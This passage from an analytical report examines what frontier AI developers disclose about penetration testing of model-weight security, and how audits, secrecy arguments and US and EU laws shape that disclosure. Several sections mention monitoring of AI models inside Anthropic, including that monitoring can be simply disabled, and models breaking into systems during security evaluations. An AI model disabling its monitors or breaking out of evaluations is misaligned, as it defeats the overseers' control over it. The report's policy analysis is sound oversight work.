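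Evidence about weight security would be especially useful here because the rest of Meta's safety assessment depends on the weights being secure. Meta says it didn't test what would happen if someone maliciously retrained Muse Spark, because it assumed a user "without access to model weights". That assumption is reasonable for the public, since Meta offers the model only through its own products, but it fails if someone steals the weights. The refusals and filters that lowered the risk from high to "moderate or lower" would then offer little protection. Readers have to rely on those five practices for assurance that the weights won't be stolen.

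### Amazon's in-house testers and one outside review

Amazon's undated *Frontier Model Safety Framework* describes the company's ordinary security at length and presents it as the foundation for protecting frontier models. It doesn't cite RAND's levels. According to an appendix, central security teams provide "penetration testing, red teaming services, and the operation of bug bounty programs" to Amazon's engineers. All software and AI projects must pass a security and safety review by one of these teams.

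Amazon is clearer than Google about who does the testing. Central teams inside the company do it, and outsiders contribute through the bug bounties. Every AI project must pass a review, but Amazon doesn't say that every review includes a penetration test. It also mentions "red teaming vendors", but they test its models "for safety and security".

The appendix gives no interval for penetration tests, although it gives specific times for many other routines: employees must prove their identity again at least once a day, security centres hand over to one another every six hours, and Amazon keeps records of physical access to its data centres for at least ten years. In November 2025 Amazon completed the same G7 questionnaire as OpenAI, which asks how often a company reviews its security measures. Amazon's answers to the questionnaire (2025) cover that question and four others with a short general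 statement and a reference back to the framework.

Amazon's framework cites one outside check that readers can look up, a public report by the security firm NCC Group on the security claims of Amazon's Nitro system, which is linked in a footnote. Nitro is the hardware and software beneath the cloud servers on which Amazon trains and runs AI models. Amazon states that Nitro's design gives no human any access to the Nitro components or to a server's main board, and that third-party design reviews have validated this approach.

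In a design review, experts examine whether a system's design supports the company's claims about it, without needing to break in. The result provides little information about mistakes engineers make later when they set up individual servers. This review also addresses a narrow risk, that Amazon's operators might access what customers run on its machines. It doesn't address the risk that a researcher with permission to use the weights of Amazon's models might copy them.

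Still, the review is relevant to Anthropic's models as well as Amazon's own. Independent evidence that operators can't see into the servers would help settle the dispute over whether a cloud provider's staff could steal Anthropic's weights, at least for Amazon servers that use Nitro as designed.

### Chinese developers

Leading Chinese developers have published much less of this kind of material. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* does not include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers in its list of companies with safety frameworks. The list dates from December 2025 and covers only frameworks, so a Chinese company may have described security tests in a technical report or on a page for customers. Theft matters less for models whose weights the developer releases publicly, as DeepSeek and Moonshot often do, but it still matters before release and for any model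 the company keeps private.

### The five companies' answers to the seven questions

The table shows grades for what each company writes about attacks on its own infrastructure. It covers the latest versions of the frameworks discussed above for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and the security section of the Muse Spark report for Meta. It leaves out the Nitro review, which examined a design.

| Question | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | xAI |
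|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the testers test? | Generic ("security infrastructure") | Generic ("security safeguards") | Absent | Generic (what its engineers build) | Absent |
| Who were they? | Absent | Generic ("third parties where appropriate") | Absent | Specific (central security teams) | Absent |
| When, and how often? | Absent | Generic (once a model is high-risk) | Absent | Absent | Absent |
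| What attacker did they imitate? | Generic ("well-resourced adversaries", as an option) | Specific about the aim (stealing weights), generic about skill | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| What did they find? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| What did the company fix? | Generic ("continually improved") | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Who can confirm it? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

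Nearly every large technology company employs people to attack its own systems, so Meta could probably truthfully make a claim like Amazon's. The difference between their entries in the table therefore doesn't mean that only Amazon tests its security. Microsoft's entries describe the testing it would require for a high-risk model, so they can't include findings until that testing has taken place.

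## Certificates, confidential reports and the case for secrecy

In the documents discussed so far, no developer reports the results of an outside attack on the systems that hold its model weights. Several developers offer certificates instead, along with confidential documents that customers can request. The usual defence is that publishing the findings would help thieves.

### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 auditors examine

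The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, sets the rules for SOC 2 audits. The company being audited describes a system and its controls, and an accounting firm checks whether the description is fair and whether the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. A Type II audit usually covers a period of three to twelve months. An ISO 27001 auditor examines how an organisation identifies security risks, chooses controls and reviews them.

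| | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | The company, usually around a service it sells | The company, which can certify all of its work or one part |
| What does the auditor examine? | Samples of records, settings and interviews that show whether the controls operated | The management system, the company's list of applicable controls, and samples of evidence |
| Does it require a penetration test? | No; the criteria mention one as an example of how to evaluate controls | No; the companion guidance suggests penetration tests or vulnerability assessments |
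| Must it cover research clusters that hold unreleased weights? | No | No |
| What can the public see? | That the report exists, and sometimes a shorter public version called SOC 3 | The certificate, with a brief statement of scope |

Many companies commission a penetration test for these audits because auditors and customers like to see one, but a certificate alone doesn't show that a test took place. PCI DSS, the standard that businesses handling payment cards have to follow, is stricter. It requires penetration tests from inside and outside the network at least once a year, and a repeat test to confirm the fixes.

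The choice of what a SOC 2 audit covers matters most for the theft of model weights. An AI developer would naturally choose the system its customers pay for, such as its API and business chatbot. It can leave out the cluster that trains next year's model, because that cluster serves no customers. A company that rents servers can also exclude the cloud provider's controls and refer readers to the provider's report. A developer can therefore truthfully say it "is SOC 2 compliant" even if no auditor has ever looked at its unreleased models.

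Even within its scope, an audit can miss weaknesses that a thief would find. Suppose staff bypass a two-person approval rule in 2% of cases, and the auditor inspects 25 cases at random. The auditor has only about a 40% chance of seeing a bypass. That may be acceptable for judging whether staff generally follow the rule, but a thief needs only one bypass.

Certificates still have some value. The auditor comes from outside the company and has a professional reputation to lose, and a company with no working controls would struggle to pass. But so many technology suppliers hold these certificates that having one does little to distinguish a well-protected AI developer from a poorly protected one.

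### What customers can read on a trust portal

Anyone can usually see the titles of a company's security documents on its trust portal. To open the more sensitive ones, a visitor typically has to give a work email address and accept a confidentiality agreement, and the portal may stamp the visitor's name on every page. These restricted documents often include a summary of a recent penetration test and the full SOC 2 report, which lists the auditor's tests and any cases where a control failed.

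Testing firms write such summaries for their clients to hand out. A typical summary is a few pages long and gives the firm's name, the dates, the product, the number of flaws at each severity level and whether the firm rechecked the fixes. It leaves out instructions for exploiting the flaws. A customer who reads one can find specific answers to most of the seven questions, whereas the public may learn only that the document exists.

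However, the answers customers get are usually about a product, because customers want to know whether their own data are safe. A bank that uses a chatbot has little reason to ask who could copy an unreleased model. The people a stolen model might harm have the strongest interest in that question, but most of them aren't customers and have no access to a customer portal.

Portals also weaken the case for secrecy. If a company gives a summary to thousands of customers, an intelligence service could get it by setting up a small business and asking. A company that shares its summaries this widely has evidently decided that a hostile reader could do little with them.

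### The argument for secrecy

The argument that a developer should publish nothing about its test results has three premises:

1. Security findings help attackers.
2. A company can't publish a useful summary without also giving away the harmful detail.
3. People who read the findings in confidence hold the company to account well enough.

Developers rarely set out the case for secrecy in full. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, comes close to stating the first two premises in its report on third-party assessments of models. It says that documentation for reviewers must balance completeness with security, particularly where details of a safeguard "could enable exploitation". But balancing the two is different from publishing nothing, and the Forum was writing about documents for chosen assessors, who see far more than the public would.

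### Fixed and unfixed flaws

Publishing findings clearly helps attackers when the company hasn't fixed the flaws. If testers found that an old password still opened the cloud account that holds the weights, publishing this would save a thief weeks of work. Model theft is also harder to remedy than most thefts, because a company can't recall copies of its weights the way it can replace a stolen password. Developers should therefore accept less risk from disclosure than most companies do.

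The same finding is nearly useless to a thief once the company has changed the password. Security researchers have worked on this principle for years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw and later publishes the technical details. An AI developer fixing its own servers has it easier than a software maker because it doesn't have to wait for millions of users to install an update.

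Fixed flaws can still carry some risk. A description of one may lead an attacker to a similar flaw, and a company can be wrong about what it has fixed, as OpenAI was about some of its patches. These are good reasons to delay publication and leave out technical details, but neither seems to justify hiding how many flaws the testers found.

Anthropic disclosed one of its own failures in detail in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web, the filters that block biological weapons content did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A flag meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging that would have recorded what they caught. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one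 of its vendors.

Publishing details of this safeguard failure in March would have been reckless, but by August the route they revealed to attackers had been closed. Anthropic said it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to check for the same gaps. This failure involved a safeguard against misuse rather than the protection of the weights, but the same reasoning applies to a flaw in a network, because keeping it secret denies other defenders a warning.

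### What a summary can leave out

The weakest part of the case for secrecy is the claim that a useful summary can't leave out the harmful detail. The details that most help an attacker are largely different from the ones an outsider needs.

| Information about a test | Use to an attacker | Use to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| The tester's name | Small, though it could make the firm a target, since it holds notes on its clients' weaknesses | Allows a check of the firm's record and independence |
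| The month and length | Almost none | Shows whether the result is recent and how hard the testers tried |
| The kinds of system in scope | Small; it hints at what nobody tested | Shows whether the test covered the weights |
| The number of flaws at each severity, and how many are fixed | Small; many open flaws would suggest that an attack could pay off | Shows what the testers achieved and whether the company acted |
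| The route the testers took | Large until the company fixes it, and some afterwards | Small for most readers, who couldn't judge it anyway |

Delaying publication reduces most of the small risks in the middle column. A company could publish last year's figures after fixing the serious flaws. It could also name the kinds of system it tested without identifying individual machines. A thief might then notice that nobody had tested staff laptops, but a competent thief would try them anyway.

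Anthropic's account of how it monitors AI models inside the company already gives a summary while leaving out harmful detail. The company disclosed how much of each kind of internal traffic its monitors sample, including one category sampled at just 0.2%, as rud.is reports. It also acknowledged a serious weakness, that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but withheld the methods, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. A count of fixed flaws in a network would reveal much less to an attacker than these disclosures did.

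The case for secrecy can also differ between questions about the same events. US Rep. Casar had asked Anthropic about its models' break-ins during security evaluations, and a letter from his office lists questions the company hadn't fully answered. One was which internal Anthropic systems a compromised model could reach. A complete public answer could guide an intruder. Another was which time period, models and types of evaluation Anthropic had covered when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It is much harder to see how that answer would help anyone break in.

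### Organisations that publish their results

Some organisations publish much more than the minimum in the table. Mullvad, a Swedish company that sells private internet connections (VPNs), hires outside firms to audit its servers and publishes reports that name the firm and grade each finding. Its customers pay for privacy and can't see the servers, so publishing the reports helps it sell its product. An AI developer has less commercial reason to do the same. Its servers are more complicated, but that doesn't prevent it from naming a firm or counting flaws.

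A public body with no product to sell has gone further. In January 2023 the inspector general of the US Department of the Interior, its independent watchdog, reported an attempt to crack the department's staff passwords. The inspectors cracked 16% of the passwords in the first 90 minutes and 21% in total, and they published the most common one, "Password-1234". The public learned that the department's passwords and password rules had been bad, and the department could change both.

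In 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which attacks other organisations' networks with their permission, published a detailed account of how its red team had broken into a federal agency. The account included the unpatched web server the team first exploited, but left out the agency's name. Leaving out the name would protect a frontier AI company less well, because there are so few that readers could often guess which one it was. A joint report on several developers could still describe the flaws they had in common.

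These organisations all face determined attackers too, so their practice counts against the idea that publishing any result at all is too dangerous. It does not show that an AI developer should publish everything, because they face different attackers and none of them holds a file whose theft would be as hard to undo.

### How financial regulators keep results confidential

Banks are a better precedent for secrecy. They face capable criminals and hostile states, and they generally don't publish the results of simulated attacks. Under CBEST, a scheme the Bank of England launched in 2014, a bank or other important financial firm hires one accredited company to research who might attack it and another to test its live systems by imitating those attackers. The regulator helps set the scope, receives the results and follows up on the firm's plan to fix what the testers found.

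TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank published in 2018, works in a similar way. Outside testers attack live systems while only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. Afterwards the attackers and defenders review the test, and the firm agrees on a plan for improvements. An official test manager follows the exercise from start to finish.

Individual results stay confidential in both schemes, but anyone can read what a CBEST or TIBER-EU test must involve. A statement that a bank has completed one is therefore much more informative than "we run regular penetration tests". The Bank of England also publishes common findings from groups of CBEST tests, such as weak access controls, poor detection of intruders and staff who fall for deception. Other banks can learn from these findings without knowing which firm had which problem.

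Banks sensibly keep such test results confidential, and their secrecy is acceptable because a regulator supervises the testing. The regulator can object to a scope that leaves out the most important systems, see a failure that the bank would rather hide and press the bank to fix it. A developer could cite the banks to defend its own secrecy, but the comparison fails if the developer chooses its own tester, scope and readers, because its testing then lacks that supervision.

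### Six hidden caveats in Anthropic's August report

Anthropic applies the secrecy argument to model weights in its risk reports. In February 2026, it marked one redaction in its list of ten security controls, in the entry requiring a second employee to approve access. It also redacted the entire preceding appendix, including the title, and cited "public safety considerations" for both redactions. In August, according to rud.is, it redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six.

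A reader can't tell why the number rose. The defences may have got worse, or Anthropic may have become more candid with the people who read the full text or more careful about what it publishes. A caveat could concern something trivial, such as an old system due for retirement next month, or it could describe a way round the control.

The redactions also make the rest of the list less reliable. If a reader picks two of the ten controls without knowing which six carry caveats, the chance that neither does is 2 in 15, or about 13%. Most arguments that a thief couldn't reach the weights would rely on more than two controls. The reader knows to be cautious only because Anthropic admitted that there were caveats, and a company that quietly deleted the same six passages would have looked more secure. The current version of Anthropic's policy requires it to disclose every redaction in a public report.

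Some of this secrecy is probably justified. If one team is exempt from using hardware keys, publishing the exemption would show a thief whom to target. Even a list of the six controls could help an attacker decide where to start. The premise about attackers is strongest here, because a caveat on a current control is much like an unfixed flaw.

But without identifying any control, Anthropic could have stated how many of the six caveats concern gaps in coverage, whether outside testers had tried to exploit any of them, and when it expects to remove them. Anthropic says in its policy that it aims to justify each redaction briefly, though often at a "very high-level". It lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy as grounds for redaction, but the list isn't exhaustive. When Anthropic cites public safety, readers learn why a passage is missing but not how serious the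 hidden problem is.

Anthropic's own model, Claude, has criticised a different redaction in the August report on similar grounds. The company gave Claude access to internal documents and asked it to review a draft. In the published review, Claude objected that Anthropic had redacted an incident in full. It considered the incident among the most informative about how Anthropic's models behave, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version, according to The Next Web. A review by the company's own product is weak evidence, but it proposed the usual solution, which is to publish the substance without the dangerous parts.

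### Who can read the full text

Whether confidential readers provide enough accountability depends on who they are. Anthropic has narrowed access within the company. Anthropic (2025) made all the text redacted from its pilot risk report broadly available to its technical employees, and asked METR to judge whether the redactions were appropriate. Until July 2026, its policy gave full reports to all staff with regular clearance. Version 3.4 of the policy guarantees them only to "at least 200" employees, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some information relevant to its risk assessment was too sensitive to share with everyone, especially as the company grew.

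Two hundred employees are a meaningful check, because many of them may know whether a control works and a company that lied to them would be taking a risk. Anthropic's policy lets staff report suspected breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and bars contract terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. But they work for the company whose report they are checking, and the policy doesn't give them a right to publish the six caveats. An employee alarmed by the caveats could at most warn the public in general terms, and outsiders would have to take the warning on trust.

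Outside readers can do more if they are free to write about what they saw. For its review of part of the February report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It later published an updated review that anticipated revisions, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public report to match them.

The August report gave a clearer example of what a confidential reader can contribute. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public sentence was compatible with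 that number, but it left an impression that the full text did not support. Redacting a caveat about security could mislead readers in the same way.

The terms of access determine how much an outside reviewer can tell the public. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but a veto might have kept the public from learning that the review existed. The reviewers expected different terms in future. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

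METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a commercial reason as well as a possible safety reason. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement, but they knew how much of the evidence they couldn't see.

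Nobody has published a comparable review of the August report's appendix on weight security. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed other sections, as did METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers models that pass the policy's threshold for automated AI research and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The six caveats might well meet the second condition, but Anthropic judged in August that its models had not passed the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time. It had not done so when the report came out, according to The Next Web.

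Reviewers chosen under this policy might also have the wrong expertise. Anthropic requires them to have significant experience in evaluating the dangerous capabilities and tendencies of models, but it doesn't mention experience in attacking or defending networks. It allows different specialists to review different sections, so it could give the security appendix to a firm with that experience. The firm could read the six caveats and state publicly whether any of them undermines Anthropic's claim to protect its weights from criminals, without revealing the caveats themselves.

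## What laws and codes require companies to disclose about testing

METR could tell the public how much evidence Anthropic had withheld because Anthropic had agreed to let it. A law can require disclosure whether or not the company agrees. Four sets of rules cover the security of model weights: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; the EU's AI Act and its code of practice; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and an Illinois law, SB 315, whose main duties begin in 2028. The three American laws require a company to describe its security practices, and penalise it for describing them falsely or failing to follow them. None of the three requires a company to have anyone test its systems by attacking them.

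### California's SB 53

Most of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, two of which relate to security testing. One is its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. The other is its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how well its measures against them work.

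The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so protecting the weights plausibly counts as a measure against such risks, and an outside penetration test plausibly counts as an assessment of that measure. But the developer only has to describe its approach. It could cover both subjects by writing that outside experts evaluate its models and that its own staff protect the weights, without having outsiders test its network.

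According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, which can be part of a system card. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which "third-party evaluators" took part. A firm that tests the developer's network might not count as an evaluator of the model's risks, so the developer could probably leave that firm out of the report.

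Developers may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. These rules cover only information that was in the original document, so they don't require a company that left its test results out of its framework to explain the omission.

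The law's reporting requirement for theft is also narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but stolen weights qualify only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury" or the incident fits another part of the definition. A company whose model was stolen would therefore probably have nothing to report if the thief hadn't yet hurt anyone with it.

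### Could "we conduct regular penetration testing" be shown false?

SB 53 prohibits developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their framework. A large developer that breaks either rule faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue.

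Whether SB 53 covers a claim such as "we conduct regular penetration testing" may depend on where the claim appears. In a framework's section on model weights, it is clearly about managing catastrophic risk. On a web page for customers worried about their own data, it may have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, so SB 53 might not apply.

If the company had never run a penetration test, the sentence would be false. If it had run one test three years earlier, the attorney general would have a decent argument, though the company could reply that the law doesn't define "regular". More likely, the company tests its chatbot every year but has never tested the servers that hold its weights. The sentence would then be literally true, and the attorney general would have to argue that it misleads because anyone reading it in a passage about weights would assume the testers had tried to reach the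 weights. That seems a good argument, but the case would be harder to win than one against a company that had never run a test.

The company also has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest mistake by the employee who drafted the framework might qualify.

A large developer also violates SB 53 if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", and the good-faith exception doesn't cover that violation. A company that writes in its framework that it conducts regular penetration testing arguably has to keep doing so. OpenAI's 2026 entry on security assurance is in the document the company designated as its framework under this law, so the attorney general could treat that entry as a commitment OpenAI has to keep.

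SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections, so California's attorney general needs evidence from elsewhere. The attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation but needs a reason to open one, which would most likely come from an employee. The law protects staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of it. A security engineer who knew that the company had stopped its tests could well qualify. The protection probably wouldn't cover an outside tester, who isn't an employee.

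The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably cost it more than the penalty.

### Liability under other laws

SB 53 leaves a company's other legal duties in place, and some of these apply to security claims unrelated to catastrophic risk. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, including false promises about data security. Companies that sell shares to the public can also face fraud claims from investors or regulators.

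In the best-known recent case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had broken into. The 2023 suit was partly over a security statement on the company's website that described practices such as access controls and strong passwords. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case but allowed the fraud claims about that statement to continue. The judge dismissed claims based on the company's press releases and blog posts because their praise for its security was too general for investors to rely on. The commission dropped the remaining claims in November 2025, so no court decided whether the security statement was fraudulent.

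The ruling suggests that vague claims are legally safer. A company is harder to sue for writing that it "takes security seriously" than for writing that an outside firm tests its weight servers every six months, because a court can check the second claim against the facts. SB 53's ban on false statements makes specific claims more believable, because a false one could be costly, but it also gives cautious legal departments a reason to delete them.

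### The EU's code of practice

Europe's rules come closer to requiring tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, but Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most advanced models to protect those models against digital and physical attack. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but it still has to comply with the Act.

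The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose drafting was led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), sets out security duties in its *Safety & Security Chapter* (online copy from the Future of Life Institute). Under Commitment 6, signatories protect their models and physical infrastructure well enough that the risks from theft and unauthorised access are acceptable. Each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and non-state attackers. xAI adopted this term in its 2026 framework. Models less capable than one anybody can already download are exempt.

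An appendix lists the measures, and its final part, on security assurance, covers checks that the other measures work. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists regular independent external security reviews among these assurance measures, along with checks on network and physical access.

Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace such reviews, or any other measure listed in the appendix, with an alternative that achieves the same objective, for instance because its infrastructure is unusual. It must justify the alternative to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. A signatory that preferred to use its own staff would need to explain how they provided the same assurance as an outsider. This is stricter than Microsoft's promise to use third parties "where appropriate", which requires no such explanation.

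### What the AI Office receives and what the public receives

Signatories give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of confirming it. They provide a Model Report by the time they put a model on the European market, although the Office can allow a short delay. They can redact that report only on the basis of national security laws. The report must describe the Security Goal, every security measure the company has implemented, and how those measures meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's report on model weights.

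The company must also include any available reports from outside security reviews. For the questions in this reference, this is the most useful duty in any of the four regimes, because the AI Office could read the testers' own account of what they attacked and found. But the duty has a large exception, because the company provides the reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, and the reviewers keep control over publication of their findings. Testing contracts usually contain confidentiality terms, so a company might be able to cite its contract to withhold a report from the AI Office. If it wanted to share the report, it could write permission into the contract beforehand.

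The public receives much less than regulators do. Signatories commit to publishing summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports "as necessary", which does not entitle readers to the testers' reports. European readers may therefore see no more about a penetration test than American readers, even if officials in Brussels have the full results.

The code also covers theft more broadly than the American laws do. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody was hurt, within five days of learning that the model was involved. This includes breaches in which weights leave the company.

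The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it can request information, demand access to models and order recalls. It could ask a company directly for the dates, scope and results of its last three penetration tests. Access to a model lets officials study how the model behaves, but doesn't obviously permit them to attack the network where the weights are stored.

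The AI Act lets the Commission fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. It could still publish a vague sentence about its testing, but it would risk a fine if it answered the Commission just as vaguely.

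### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act nearly required companies' security to meet a standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the legislature's version for requiring "reasonable" safety protocols and cybersecurity protections. Under that version, the state could have argued that a company's security wasn't good enough, even if the company described it honestly. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

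The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law. It covers the same ten subjects, bans false statements in the same way and allows the same redactions. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for false statements, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

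New York's wording could give readers more information than California's. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a Californian one must describe how the company "approaches" it. A single sentence about regular penetration testing might be enough in California, but it would be hard to call detailed. Nobody has yet tested how much detail New York will require.

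The more important difference is the regulator, a new office that the act creates within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office may consider requiring developers to report or publish more if this would improve safety and transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has enforced cybersecurity rules before. It already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to run penetration tests from inside and outside their networks at least once a year. The office could propose that AI developers publish the date and scope of their latest test, but it may not be able to require a test, because its power under the act concerns information.

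### Illinois and its annual audits

California and New York both lack a clear way to verify that a developer follows its framework, according to the law firm Akerman. Illinois requires an audit for this purpose, and is the only one of the three states to do so, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Section 10 requires these developers to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the security of unreleased weights. The audit therefore checks security controls only against what the company has written about them.

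If a company writes that an outside firm attacks the servers that hold its model weights every six months, its auditor can ask for two reports from the past year and check which servers the firm attacked. If another company writes that it "maintains appropriate safeguards", its auditor has little to check, so that company may well get the cleaner audit report.

Section 10 also contains the ban on false statements, so an auditor could examine the company's other claims about managing catastrophic risk, including any in its system cards. The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls" in detail. The act doesn't specify whether these include technical defences, such as limits on who can copy weights, or just the management arrangements for following the framework. Either way, the auditor has no duty to attempt any attacks, so the audit is more like a SOC 2 examination than a penetration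 test.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in the safety of frontier models, but the act doesn't mention experts in network security. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a company can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year.

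The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer may restrict note-taking, copying and removing materials, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Such limits are sensible for a document that lists unfixed flaws, but they make it harder for an auditor to compare test results from year to year.

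Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The public will learn whether the company substantially complied, who worked on the audit, what methods they used and what kinds of information they reviewed. It should also learn about any material departures from Section 10, unless the company has a permitted reason to redact them.

The state's own officials get little more than the public does. The company redacts its report before sending it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency (DLA Piper, 2026). If the purpose of redaction is to keep secrets from thieves, it is strange to withhold the same material from the attorney general. British bank regulators, by contrast, see the results of CBEST tests. The act exempts any unredacted report that officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters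 evidently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one, perhaps during an investigation.

### Proposals for a federal law

Members of Congress have proposed federal rules for frontier AI, but none of the bills had become law by early December 2026. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal statute could replace California's disclosure duties or add to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants federal agencies to have the power to set and enforce standards. Such a standard could specify how often an outsider must test the systems that hold model weights, which none of the three states does.

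### One sentence under four regimes

Suppose a company writes in its framework, under the heading "Protecting model weights", that "third-party experts regularly test our systems". Suppose also that one outside firm has tested the company in the past two years. The firm attacked the servers that handle customers' requests and found two critical flaws, one of which has not been fixed. Nobody has tested the cluster that holds the weights.

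| Regime | What a regulator could find out | What a member of the public could find out |
|---|---|---|
| California | Only the published text, until the attorney general investigates and obtains the firm's report | The sentence, and a notice of any redaction |
| EU, if the company signed the code | The firm's report, if its contract allows; otherwise the company's own account of its defences, and its answers to any questions from the Commission | Whatever the company includes in its published summaries |
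| New York, from 2027 | The same as in California, plus anything the new office decides to require | A fuller description, if the state enforces the words "in detail" |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The auditor's report with the company's redactions; more if the attorney general investigates | A summary of the audit and the same redacted report |

In California and New York, an official would have to suspect a problem first, and the sentence gives no cause for suspicion. The AI Office could find the problem in its routine work, because a competent reader of the firm's report would notice that the weight cluster was missing from the list of targets. The Illinois auditor could notice too, but would then have to decide whether testing the wrong servers was a material departure from a promise to test "our systems". A strict auditor would say it was, citing the heading above the sentence, but a lenient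 one could reasonably conclude that the company had tested some of its systems and had never promised to test the weight cluster.

The public probably would not learn about the open flaw under any of the four regimes, and shouldn't until the company has fixed it. But the public also might not learn that the testing did not cover the weights. That disclosure is most likely in Illinois, if the auditor reports the gap and the company doesn't redact it on cybersecurity grounds.

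## Outside reviews, ratings and incidents as checks on the claims

Illinois's compulsory audits begin in 2028. Until then, anyone who doubts a developer's claims about its security testing can turn to outside reviews that the company has agreed to, ratings that researchers compile from its documents, and incident reports. All three were plentiful in 2026, but very little of this material covered whether outside testers had tried to reach a company's model weights, or how far they got.

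### What an auditor would see

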